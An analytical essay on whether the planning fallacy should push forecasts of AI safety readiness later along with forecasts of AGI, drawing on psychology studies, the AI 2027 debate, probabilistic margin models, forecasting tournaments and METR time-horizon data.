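# If AI Takes Longer Than Expected, Will Alignment and Governance Take Longer Too?

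## The planning fallacy and the argument about AI

The planning fallacy is the tendency of people to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks ran late. People cite it as a warning against optimistic schedules of all kinds, and some now apply it to artificial intelligence. They argue that building a machine that can do most of what people can do is a very complicated project, and that complicated projects finish late, so the machine will probably arrive later than forecast.

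If complicated projects finish late, then so will the research on controlling AI systems and the writing of rules for them, because both are complicated projects. Whether the extra time from a later arrival of AI improves safety therefore depends on whether this work is finished before the systems arrive.

*Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most cognitive work, though forecasters often replace that loose definition with something they can check. In *AI Timelines*, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil (2023) compared their forecasts of when AI could automate 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. Their medians (the dates by which each thought this was as likely as not to have happened) were 13, 4 and 40 years away, respectively.

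The *capability date* is when AI reaches the level whose risks the safeguards have to handle. That level may be AGI or something short of it, depending on the risk. The *readiness date* is when the alignment methods, standards and institutions needed for that level are in working use. The *margin* is the capability date minus the readiness date. If the capability date is 2034 and the readiness date is 2031, the margin is three years. A negative margin means the safeguards are ready too late.

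### Inside and outside views

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Defense Department's research agency that later papers cite in its 1979 version, they distinguished two kinds of information a forecaster can use: singular information about the case at hand, such as the building, contractor and site, and distributional information about how similar cases turned out. People planning a project rely heavily on singular information and neglect distributional information, even when they have plenty of it. Kahneman and Tversky called this the "internal approach" and recommended an "external approach", in which the planner asks how long such projects usually take. Most writers now call these the inside view and the outside view.

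The inside view goes wrong partly because small risks add up. A building finishes on time only if the materials arrive, the workers don't strike and the weather is good. A planner can be right that each problem is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may still be large. For example, if ten independent problems each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 65%.

Kahneman and Tversky wrote that adding an allowance for slippage rarely suffices, because people anchor on the original estimate and the padded figure stays too close to it. They also saw that the outside view has no comparable cases to draw on when a problem is essentially unique, such as predicting when someone will find an effective cure for leukemia. AGI looks like another such case. As a partial remedy for new products, they suggested comparing the percentage by which projects overran their budgets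 instead of their absolute costs. Those percentages can be compared even between unlike technologies, since overruns reflect how realistic the planning was.

The same method works for time. The *slip factor* is a task's actual duration divided by its forecast duration, so a slip factor of 2 means the task took twice as long as forecast. In 1957, the planners of the Sydney Opera House expected to complete it in early 1963. A scaled-down version opened in 1973, so the slip factor was between 2.5 and 3.

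### The thesis students

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) include the opera house among the opening examples in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They acknowledge that it has a weakness as evidence about psychology, because promoters of public works may understate time and cost on purpose to win approval. They therefore studied students to find out whether people deceive themselves when they have nobody to persuade.

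Their first study followed 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were in the final semester of an honors thesis course. An interviewer telephoned each student and asked them to predict, as accurately as possible, when they would hand in their finished thesis. The interviewer also asked for a best-case date and a worst-case date. The course coordinator then recorded when each thesis came in.

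| Students' forecast | Average predicted days | Average actual days | Share finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

These averages give a slip factor of about 1.6. The true figure is higher, because the averages leave out four students who still had not finished when the records stopped two semesters later. Fewer than half the students met even their worst-case date.

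The forecasts were still good at predicting who would finish before whom, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual days. Their overall level was off, but a multiplier might correct that kind of error.

In a later study in the same paper, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. About three quarters of what they said concerned the future, nearly all of it plans for how the work would go, and 7% concerned past experience. This is roughly the inside view, although Buehler and colleagues found no link between what a student talked about and how accurate the forecast was.

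They also tried to correct the bias. In an experiment with 123 students and a one-hour computer assignment, recalling past assignments did little. A second group worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual habits, then described a plausible way that could happen. On average, they predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0 days, while a control group predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. But the typical error was no smaller (1.9 days against 1.8), because the exercise had made some students too pessimistic, which offset the optimism of others in the average. Lengthening an AI forecast to correct for optimism may similarly remove a bias in one direction without making any particular date more accurate.

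### Other people's deadlines

All of this concerns people forecasting their own work. *Backward planning*, a later article, reports that the bias has been documented across a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks, but these are also tasks that forecasters carry out themselves. Forecasting someone else's work is different, and Buehler and colleagues tested that too.

They recruited 123 new students as observers and matched each one to a student from the untreated group of the computer experiment. Every observer saw the matched student's deadline and predicted completion date. Some also saw the student's plans, some saw the student's record on earlier assignments, and some saw both. On average, the students had predicted 5.5 days and the observers predicted 8.5. The work actually took 6.8 days, so the students underestimated and the observers overestimated. The observers were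 no more accurate than the students. Their predictions were off by 2.7 days on average, compared with 1.8 for the students, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

Nearly half of the observers mentioned the other student's history, compared with 2.4% of the students forecasting for themselves. The observers were also much more likely to imagine obstacles, but their forecasts were no more accurate. The popular version of the finding is more favorable to outsiders. According to the LessWrong essay *Planning Fallacy*, experienced outsiders are often "much less optimistic and much more accurate" than the people doing the work. Only the first half of that claim fits this experiment, though its observers were students with a page of notes rather than experienced outsiders.

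### Hofstadter's law and AI 2027

Programmers know a folk version of the planning fallacy as Hofstadter's law, after the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter: a task takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for this law. The law is humorous, but it is close to what Kahneman and Tversky said about padding.

Some AI forecasters already allow for the planning fallacy. In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave 2027 as his median for the remote-jobs milestone. The software engineer Steve Newman, posting on LessWrong as snewman, quoted his explanation in comments. Kokotajlo found a date as early as 2025 entirely plausible, but he had learned that "things take longer than I expect", so he applied a slip factor of 2 in advance, doubling the wait from two years to four.

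Kokotajlo later became lead author of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from the spring of 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at everything. Its timeline was close to his median when the team began writing, his co-author Eli Lifland recalled in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The forecast behind the scenario passes through milestones, from an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, to artificial superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. For each gap between milestones, the team estimated how long human researchers would need without AI help, then how much AI would speed them up. The human-only times sum to well over a century, but the speed-ups, which eventually exceed a thousandfold, reduce that to a few years.

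Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, gave four reasons for thinking the forecast too aggressive. The fourth was Hofstadter's law. He argued that nobody can anticipate all the difficulties of a project, and that the ones they miss make it longer on average. Building superintelligence would be an extremely complex project, and he considered breaking it into a fairly simple set of milestones and estimating each one "fertile territory" for the law.

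One of the scenario's authors replied in the comments that the law "is basically just the planning fallacy" and that the criticism was reasonable to the extent that the team had reached its dates by "doing something that looks like planning". To that extent, the team probably had a bias to correct. The author wanted to think more about how much this applied.

Another commenter agreed that Hofstadter's law applies to the human-only times, but not to the speed-ups, because a speed-up is measured against the pace humans would actually have managed, so slippage cancels out. The commenter added that the human-only times were already long. Slippage in those times would delay the forecast much more in the early stages than in the late ones. The team estimated that the last gap, from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in general, would take 95 human-only years. With the 250-fold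 speed-up assumed at the start of that gap, 95 years takes less than five months, and doubling it adds less than five more. The first long gap, up to the superhuman coder, came to between 30 and 75 months, at a stage when AI was assumed to speed up the work by a factor of 1.6 at most. Doubling that gap delays the forecast by between a year and a half and six years. These calculations are illustrations, and they hold each speed-up fixed at its starting value.

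A third reply came from someone who had helped build the model and whose median forecast for AGI had moved from around 2060 to 2031 in the three years to 2025. Adding time for Hofstadter's law would have made the older forecast even worse. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman (2025) agreed that a history of underpredicting AI is valid evidence for discounting the law, or conceivably for applying it in reverse. He still leaned toward longer timelines because AI's benchmark scores at the time were well ahead of its usefulness in real work, but he called this an intuition.

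### The argument, step by step

Newman's concern was capability. Safety evaluations come up in his original post only as one of the many chores involved in building a model. To get from his point to a claim about safety takes some further steps:

1. Complex plans usually run late, including the plans of people who know that such plans run late.
2. Forecasts of AGI resemble plans: they divide the road into stages and estimate each one.
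3. Schedules for alignment research, safety standards and new institutions are plans too.
4. So anyone who moves the capability date later because of premise 1 has the same reason to move the readiness date later.
5. Therefore a later AGI date does not by itself give safety more room.

The first premise rests on the psychology above and describes a bias in one direction, not just uncertainty about the future. Kokotajlo stressed this difference in a reply that appears in *All of davidconrad's Comments + Replies*, a LessWrong page. He argued that unknown unknowns should widen a forecast toward both earlier and later dates. Only a bias justifies moving the whole forecast later.

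The second premise is Newman's, and forecasters dispute whether AGI forecasts are plans. Kokotajlo told Newman that Hofstadter's law applies fully to forecasts about assembling known ingredients but not to forecasts that extrapolate trends, and Newman agreed.

The third looks safer. A researcher who says that a method will be ready in three years, or a committee that promises a standard by next spring, is forecasting its own work, as the thesis students were. Many AGI forecasters work outside the AI companies and are predicting what other people will build, which puts them closer to the observers, who erred toward pessimism. A one-hour assignment is very different from either kind of project, but if the experiments carry over at all, they give more reason to lengthen the safety schedule than to lengthen the AGI forecast.

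Correcting for the planning fallacy changes people's beliefs about when AGI and readiness will arrive, but it doesn't delay either one. The fourth step is therefore compatible with the fact that actually delaying AGI would allow more time to prepare. Learning that the AGI forecast was too early is good news about the margin only if the readiness forecast was sound, and premise 3 is a reason to doubt that it was. Whether the estimated margin grows or shrinks, and by how much, depends on the length of each schedule and its slip factor.

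Apart from any bias, safety work might also run later because people may take longer when they believe they have more time. In the computer experiment, Buehler and colleagues randomly gave half the students a one-week deadline and the other half a two-week deadline. For the same hour of work, the first group finished after 4.3 days on average and the second after 9.1. AGI has no fixed due date, so the parallel is loose, but a safety team could well start later or choose slower projects if the date it was told to expect moved from 2030 to 2040.

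The conclusion includes the words "by itself" because some delays have specific causes. If a shortage of chips held up the training of large models, AGI would arrive later, but work on safety standards could continue as before. The argument doesn't rule out expecting a delay for a reason like that, and applies only to someone who expects AGI to be late because things always take longer and who has not yet said the same about safety.

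## What happens to the gap when both schedules slip

Even if a forecaster accepts that both AGI and its safeguards will be late, they still have to decide how to lengthen each forecast. Adding the same number of years to both leaves the gap between them unchanged, while multiplying both by the same slip factor widens it. If one side slips more than the other, the order of arrival can change. Three invented pairs of schedules, counted in years from today, show how much these choices affect the gap.

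| Planned capability time | Planned safety time | Planned margin | Margin if both take 3 years longer | Margin if both double | Margin if only safety doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −8 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −4 |
| 20 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 10 |

If both schedules slip by the same number of years, the gap between them stays the same. An emergency that stopped all AI work for a year, including work on alignment and governance, would have this effect.

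If both schedules slip by the same factor, the two dates stay in the same order but the gap between them grows. In the first row, safety is planned to arrive one year after capability. If both schedules double, capability takes 12 years and safety 14, so the world spends two years instead of one with systems it can't yet make safe. Kahneman and Tversky's advice to compare overruns as percentages suggests that an equal factor is the better model of a shared planning bias.

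If safety needs only 5 years and AGI needs 20, as in the third row, doubling both widens safety's lead from 15 years to 30. Equal slippage therefore gives safety more time only where safety was already going to arrive first.

### When one side slips more

Call the planned times C for capability and S for safety, and their slip factors kC and kS. The actual times are then kC × C and kS × S, and the margin is the first minus the second. Safety arrives first if kS × S is smaller than kC × C, which is the same as

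kS / kC < C / S

The left side is safety's slippage relative to capability's, and the right side is how much relative slippage the plan can absorb. If capability is planned to take 6 years and safety 5, the right side is 1.2. If capability then takes 1.5 times as long as planned, safety still finishes first as long as it takes less than 1.8 times as long as planned. If safety is instead planned to take 7 years, the right side is about 0.86, so safety has to slip less than capability to catch up.

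Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the early 2000s that advanced AI would be dangerous by default, argued in Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* that a careful project would take longer than one that cuts every corner, even if both had the same ideas and computing power. He expected the careful project to need at least 50% more serial time (calendar time for steps that must be done in order) or two more years, whichever is less. If the careless project took six years, the careful one would need at least eight.

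Most of his evidence comes from other kinds of engineering. Engineers can't repair a space probe after launch, so they test it far more beforehand. NASA has produced almost bug-free software for some projects at about 100 times the usual cost per line. Builders who don't know which part will fail have to strengthen all of them. He also thought that people who expected alignment to add little time weren't making the usual correction for optimism. He recalled that early AI researchers gave computer vision to two undergraduates as a summer project.

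These examples are better evidence that safety work needs a longer schedule than that it will slip by a larger factor. A manager who knows that mission-critical software takes longer can put the extra time in the schedule, and then it isn't slippage. The computer vision story is about slippage, but it concerns a capability that turned out to be hard, and that kind of delay would lengthen both schedules. Yudkowsky's best reason for unequal slippage is that a safe system has to work under conditions that nobody can fully test in advance. The problems that appear under those conditions are hard to schedule for because nobody knows how many there are until late in the work.

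### Chances instead of dates

Nobody knows how long advanced AI or the safety work will take, so a forecaster needs the probability that the safety work finishes first. A convenient model treats both durations as lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. A lognormal duration can't be negative, and it has a long tail of very late outcomes.

Some evidence supports using the lognormal distribution. Trietsch, Mazmanyan and colleagues (2012) tested it against records of project activities from several sources and found that it fit, once they allowed for rounding and for people who finish early but report finishing on time. Those records cover individual activities in ordinary projects, and the time needed to solve an open research problem may have an even longer tail.

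If both durations are lognormal, the chance that safety is first is

Φ((ln median C − ln median S) / √(σC² + σS² − 2ρσCσS))

- ln is the natural logarithm, and the medians are the durations that each side is as likely to exceed as not.
- σC and σS measure how uncertain each duration is. At σ = 0.5, there is about a two-in-three chance that the actual duration lies within a factor of 1.65 of the median. For a median of 6 years, that means between 3.6 and 9.9 years.
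- ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of the two durations. It is 0 if a delay on one side carries no information about the other, and 1 if they always run long or short together.
- Φ turns the result into a probability. It gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number, so Φ(0) is 50%.

The top of the fraction is safety's typical lead, and the bottom is the uncertainty about that lead. Doubling both medians adds ln 2 to each logarithm, which cancels, so the probability doesn't change. These are the results with σ at 0.5 on both sides:

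| Median capability and safety times | Chance safety is first, ρ = 0 | Chance safety is first, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5 years | 60% | 72% |
| 12 and 10 years (both doubled) | 60% | 72% |
| 6 and 10 years (only safety doubled) | 24% | 5% |
| 6 and 7 years | 41% | 31% |

A σ of 0.5 is probably too narrow. *PERT 21* (Trietsch and Baker, 2011) reported that the standard deviation of activity times was typically about as large as the mean, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.83. More uncertainty moves every answer toward 50%, so with that value for both schedules and no correlation, the 60% falls to 56% and the 24% rises to 33%.

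Forecasters have seldom compared when AGI will arrive with when alignment will be solved. *Safety timelines* (Apart Research, 2022) describes a meeting in London where fourteen people drew their AGI forecasts on a whiteboard and then tried to do the same for alignment. Very few had ever worked out a date for alignment, and those who gave one arrived at 2037. Apart Research then drew random dates from a bell curve centered on 2037, with a standard deviation of 10 years, and compared them with dates from the forecasting site Metaculus for a weak form of AGI. Alignment was solved first in 59% of the draws.

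Apart Research presented the curve as an illustration and called the date optimistic. Its bell curve puts about 7% of the probability before 2022, when the problem was still unsolved, which a lognormal curve would avoid. The calculation also draws the two dates independently, which amounts to setting ρ to zero.

Forecasters on Metaculus itself were much gloomier. In April 2022, according to Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*, they gave a 10% chance that the control problem would be solved before the first AGI, which they expected around 2037. The control problem includes alignment and other ways of keeping an AI in check, such as limiting what it can do. Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved*, a question about weak AGI, shows a forecast of 1%.

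With σ at 0.5 and no correlation between the two schedules, the formula implies that a 10% forecast puts the median time for safety at about 2.5 times the median for capability, or 37 years against 15. With ρ at 0.8, the median for safety would only have to be about 22 years. But the formula assumes that safety work eventually succeeds, and some of the pessimists may have thought that it never would.

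### Delays with a common cause

Correlation can turn a moderate disadvantage into a near-certain loss, as the drop from 24% to 5% shows. Trietsch and Baker's model of project delays helps explain why. They treat each activity's duration as the product of its own factor and a factor shared by the whole project. If the shared factor is 1.5, every activity takes 50% longer.

Records from five projects were used to test whether activities in a project run late or early independently. If they did, their delays would partly cancel, and total durations would stay close to the forecast. Instead, whole projects ran slow or fast. Three of the five totals were so high or so low that the independent model gave less than a 1% chance of a total at least that extreme in the same direction.

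If capability and safety share a factor like this, it multiplies both durations, so it doesn't affect which is shorter. Only causes of delay that differ between them can change the order. At ρ = 0.8, the common factor accounts for 80% of the variance in the logarithm of each duration, and only the other 20% could let the slower side overtake. A high correlation therefore favors whichever side has the shorter median. It raises safety's chance of finishing first from 60% to 72% when safety is a year ahead, and lowers it from 41% to 31% when safety is a year behind.

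A shared cause can delay several parts of a project at once. If planners overestimate how mature a technology is, for example, its design, fabrication and testing will all take longer than planned, according to the US Government Accountability Office's scheduling guide. In AI, large models might prove harder to understand than researchers expected, which could make them harder to improve and to control. A collapse in funding could also slow both AI development and work on alignment and governance. Some safety work can't start until capable models exist, so a delay in the models delays that work too.

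GAO also simulated the construction of a house with and without a 90% correlation between related trades. The correlation moved the median completion date by only one day, but it moved the date with an 80% chance of being met from March 4 to March 9. Common causes thus make each date more uncertain while making it easier to predict which of two dates will come first. A forecaster could therefore be fairly sure that safety will arrive after AGI while having very little idea when AGI will arrive.

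A cause can also push the two dates in opposite directions. If a company moved researchers from its safety team to its capability team, capability work would speed up and safety work would slow down. GAO considers negative correlation less common in program management, and a moderate amount changes little in this example, where a ρ of −0.5 lowers the 60% to 58%. Nobody has measured ρ for AI, which is a larger problem. According to GAO, schedulers often have no data on correlations either and rely on expert judgment.

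### Waiting for the last part

So far we have treated safety as having a single duration. But readiness requires alignment methods, standards and institutions, and if all of them are essential, we are ready only when the last one is.

Project managers call the resulting delay merge bias. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the example of a building that must pass electrical and plumbing tests before it is complete. If each test has a 60% chance of finishing on time and they are independent, the chance that both do is 36%, so the building will probably be late even though each test will probably be on time. Adding a heating and cooling test, also at 60%, lowers that chance to 22%. In the schedule for a Coast Guard ship, GAO found 57 activities leading into one delivery milestone, which was already five days behind.

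A method, a standard and an institution would each need about an 84% chance of being on time for there to be a 60% chance that all three are. A readiness date estimated from alignment research alone is therefore probably too early, even if the estimate for the research is sound.

Shared causes help in this case. If the three parts always ran late together, all of them would be on time in 60% of cases instead of 22%. With a correlation of 0.8, the figure would be about 45%. These numbers are illustrative, but it matters which delays are correlated. Correlation between safety and capability delays favors whichever is ahead, while correlation among the parts of safety makes them more likely to be ready together.

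Building AGI also requires several parts, including chips, electricity and research ideas, so merge bias applies to any one company's plan. But several companies are trying, and AGI arrives when the first one succeeds. If three developers each have an independent 40% chance of success by a given date, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78%. Capability is late only if every developer is late, whereas safety is late if even one essential part is missing.

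How much this matters depends on whether all three parts of safety are essential. GAO's *Path Convergence* advises planners to check whether any activity with a great many predecessors is unnecessary or has an alternative. If any two of the three parts were enough, the 22% would rise to 65%, and if any one were enough, to 94%. For example, monitoring might keep a system safe enough while alignment methods are unfinished, or a strong regulator might stop companies from using systems that don't meet a draft standard.

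*How hard a problem is alignment*, a 2026 essay on the Alignment Forum, gives this view some support. It argues that safety work in most fields consists of adding layers of precaution until the result is safe enough. It also says that outside controls should be useful for somewhat misaligned systems near the human level, but compares using them on superintelligence to securing a bicycle with a lock that is easy to crack. Whether one part can stand in for another therefore depends on how capable the system is, and the all-parts calculation fits better when the capability date refers to systems closer to superintelligence.

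### A schedule worked backward from 2051

JJ Hepburn (2021), in *Implication of AI timelines on planning and solutions*, applied the planning fallacy to alignment explicitly, by working back from the arrival of transformative AI. The term usually means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Hepburn chose the numbers for ease of demonstration:

1. Transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2051. Waiting for the median leaves too much chance of being late, so the deadline is 2036, about 170 months away.
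2. Developers need five years to turn a solution sketched on a whiteboard into a working system, so the sketch has to exist by 2031.
3. Research runs late, so the team should plan to finish in half the remaining time. That makes the target 2026, about 52 months away.

A median 30 years away has become a target less than five years away. Subtracting five years from 170 months leaves 110 months, not the 104 given in the post, but the halfway point falls in 2026 with either figure.

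Moving the deadline from the median to the 10% date is a reasonable choice about acceptable risk, unrelated to the planning fallacy, but it doesn't give 90% protection unless the safety schedule is certain to hold. If the arrival time for capability is lognormal and fits Hepburn's two dates, and the completion time for safety is independent, with a median of 15 years and a σ of 0.5, safety comes first about 83% of the time.

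The 10% date also has to refer to the right event. In *AI Risk timelines*, Colbourn (2026) made a similar case for treating this date as the deadline, and argued that it had already arrived because forecasts gave a 10% chance of AGI within the year. A commenter replied that the forecasts were about the wrong thing. One of them predicts when a single system will pass a Turing test, a language test, a school mathematics exam and a video game, and a system could do all that without being dangerous. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* instead recommends preparing for the whole range of possible dates with a portfolio of work. A portfolio can include projects that would be useful only after 2036, which a single deadline would rule out.

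The five years for implementation are an assumption. Hepburn did not lengthen them, even though putting a known design into use looks more like an ordinary project than finding the design does. Alignment may also not come as one solution followed by one implementation. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, told Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. If so, no single whiteboard date matters as much. He added that current models are not really superhuman yet, so the hardest version of the problem is still ahead.

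The halving has a more basic weakness, which is that Hepburn worked out how much time is available but never estimated how much alignment needs. If researchers honestly expect the work to take 52 months and their slip factor is 2, they will finish within the 104 months available. If they expect 104 months, it will take 208, whatever the target is, and the solution won't be in use until about 2044. A tight target may still help, since the students in Buehler and colleagues' study who had the shorter deadline finished sooner. But their task was an hour of coursework, and a tighter deadline won't necessarily help people solve an open research problem faster.

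Hepburn also corrected only one side. The planning fallacy doubles the research time, but the date for transformative AI stays at 2036. The table shows where the target falls if a slip factor of 2 applies to different parts of the schedule, counting from 2021:

| What takes twice as long as forecast | Target for the whiteboard solution |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2031 |
| Research (Hepburn's version) | 2026 |
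| Research and implementation | 2023–24 |
| Research and transformative AI | 2033–34 |
| Research, implementation and transformative AI | 2031 |

If all the durations double, the target returns to where it was before any correction. The 10% date moves from 15 years away to 30, and implementation takes 10 years. That leaves 20 years, enough for research that its planners expect to take 10. Hepburn's five-year acceleration comes entirely from treating safety as more prone to delay than capability.

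Correcting only the safety schedule may be right, because that schedule is a plan for the planners' own work, while the date for transformative AI is mostly a forecast of what others will do. Caution also supports this correction, since a safety team loses less by finishing early than by finishing late. The approach is consistent if the capability forecast isn't biased toward early dates, which has to be judged by how such forecasts have turned out. Neither reason supports the opposite choice, which is to move AGI later because projects run late but leave the safety plan unchanged.

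Finishing safety research early also has drawbacks. One commenter doubted that anyone would trust a solution written in 2026 for a system built in 2050, because machine learning would change so much by then. Hepburn replied that 2026 was the planned date for the solution and 2050 the median estimate for the AI, and that research delays, implementation and an earlier arrival of AI could close the gap. Another participant thought alignment was much harder to study while models were small, and wanted to test a method on an AI about as intelligent as a dog, even if none was likely before 2036. If that is right, some safety work can't be moved earlier, even with more funding.

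By 2026, the target year, alignment researchers had made progress but had no finished solution. *How hard a problem is alignment* gives a rough guess that 10% to 20% of the work was done, where the higher figure excludes routine work that AI might take over. The field had been growing by about 20% a year, and five more years at that rate would bring the total to between 25% and 50%. The essay proposes raising growth to 50% a year, which would bring the total to between 40% and 80% over the same period.

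The same figures suggest that the work would take about 9 to 13 years at the current growth rate of 20%, and about 6 to 7½ years at 50%, if progress keeps pace with effort. The author assumed that superintelligence was 5 to 20 years away. At the current growth rate, the work could therefore finish anywhere from 11 years before superintelligence arrives to 8 years after, if neither schedule slips. If both took 1.6 times as long, as the thesis students did, the range would widen to about 18 years before and 13 years after.

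## How dated forecasts and promises have turned out

Some AI forecasts and a few of AI companies' safety promises are now old enough to check. The slip factor applies to both, and a factor below 1 means progress came sooner than forecast.

Who made the forecast also matters. In Buehler and colleagues' experiments, students were too optimistic about their own coursework, while observers were too pessimistic about other people's. Outsiders' predictions about AI and developers' promises about their own projects could therefore be wrong in opposite directions, and averaging them together would hide both errors.

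### What outsiders expected in 2022

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics from 169 people. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, and the other 89 were experts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

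| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four, and the superforecasters did so by more.

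By contrast, the same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

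The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' for AI, but less accurate for hydrogen and carbon capture. Delaying every technology forecast in the tournament, on the grounds that things take longer than people expect, would have improved the climate forecasts and made the AI forecasts worse.

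Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. Still, the result fits Kokotajlo's comment to Newman that Hofstadter's law applies to plans for assembling known ingredients and not to extrapolated trends.

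Most of the tournament's long-range questions are still open. Hadshar and the institute report that the median superforecaster expected an advanced AI system in 2060 and the median expert in 2046. To count as advanced, a single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews and learn a classic Atari game quickly.

The answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. Superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. A follow-up survey defined AGI as AI that could cheaply replace human labor or transform the world as profoundly, and superforecasters gave that a 13% chance by 2070. Calculating a slip factor for AGI requires first deciding which of these events counts.

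### Longer and longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks their progress with a measure called the time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR's researchers get these times by having skilled people do the tasks, which are mostly in software.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, had seen reasonably compelling arguments for much faster progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. That didn't happen. Progress sped up, but by much less than those arguments implied. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), he estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 135 days so far that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically.

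A larger acceleration came later. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and time horizons of up to 27 hours. The best models had managed about 50 minutes in March 2025. Extending the seven-month trend from there would have predicted 27 hours in early 2028, after 35 months. It took 20 months, a slip factor of about 0.6. This is only an illustration, because METR introduced new and harder tasks in between.

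Uncertainty about the exact time horizons doesn't affect dates very much. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times. A plausible systematic error could make the time horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error that large shifts the date at which models reach a given time horizon by only about four months.

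How well the tasks represent real work matters more. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's measure with data on AI's performance inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the forecast task lengths were 33 times those observed at OpenAI and 41 times those observed at Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's current pace. The gap at OpenAI also widened between June and October 2026, so real work may be further behind than that. These data give some support to Newman's intuition that benchmark scores run ahead of usefulness, even though AI has beaten the older trend on the benchmark itself.

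### AI 2027 against the calendar

Unlike the 2022 superforecasters, *AI 2027* predicted very fast progress, and the first check suggested that this was too fast. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a slip factor of about 1.5, close to the thesis students' 1.6. By July, newer data had raised the estimate to about 75%, a slip factor of about 1.3.

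The scenario was clearly too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix bugs in real software. It predicted a best score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. Respondents to a survey reviewed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also overestimated the score, expecting 88% by the end of 2025 when the result was 81%. But they underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

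Even a precise forecast can be difficult to grade. Progress on one of METR's measures was running at 104% of the pace in the team's forecasting model, but at 66% of the pace in the team's published graph, which contained an error.

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario and work at the AI Futures Project, have since moved their forecasts later and then earlier. The scenario had AI automating all coding by early 2027. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. That milestone is an *automated coder*, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved those medians earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030. METR's trend had continued faster than expected, and Anthropic's latest model had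 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, the team shortened them sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They meant AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

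The biggest single influence on the change, among many, was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which put Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

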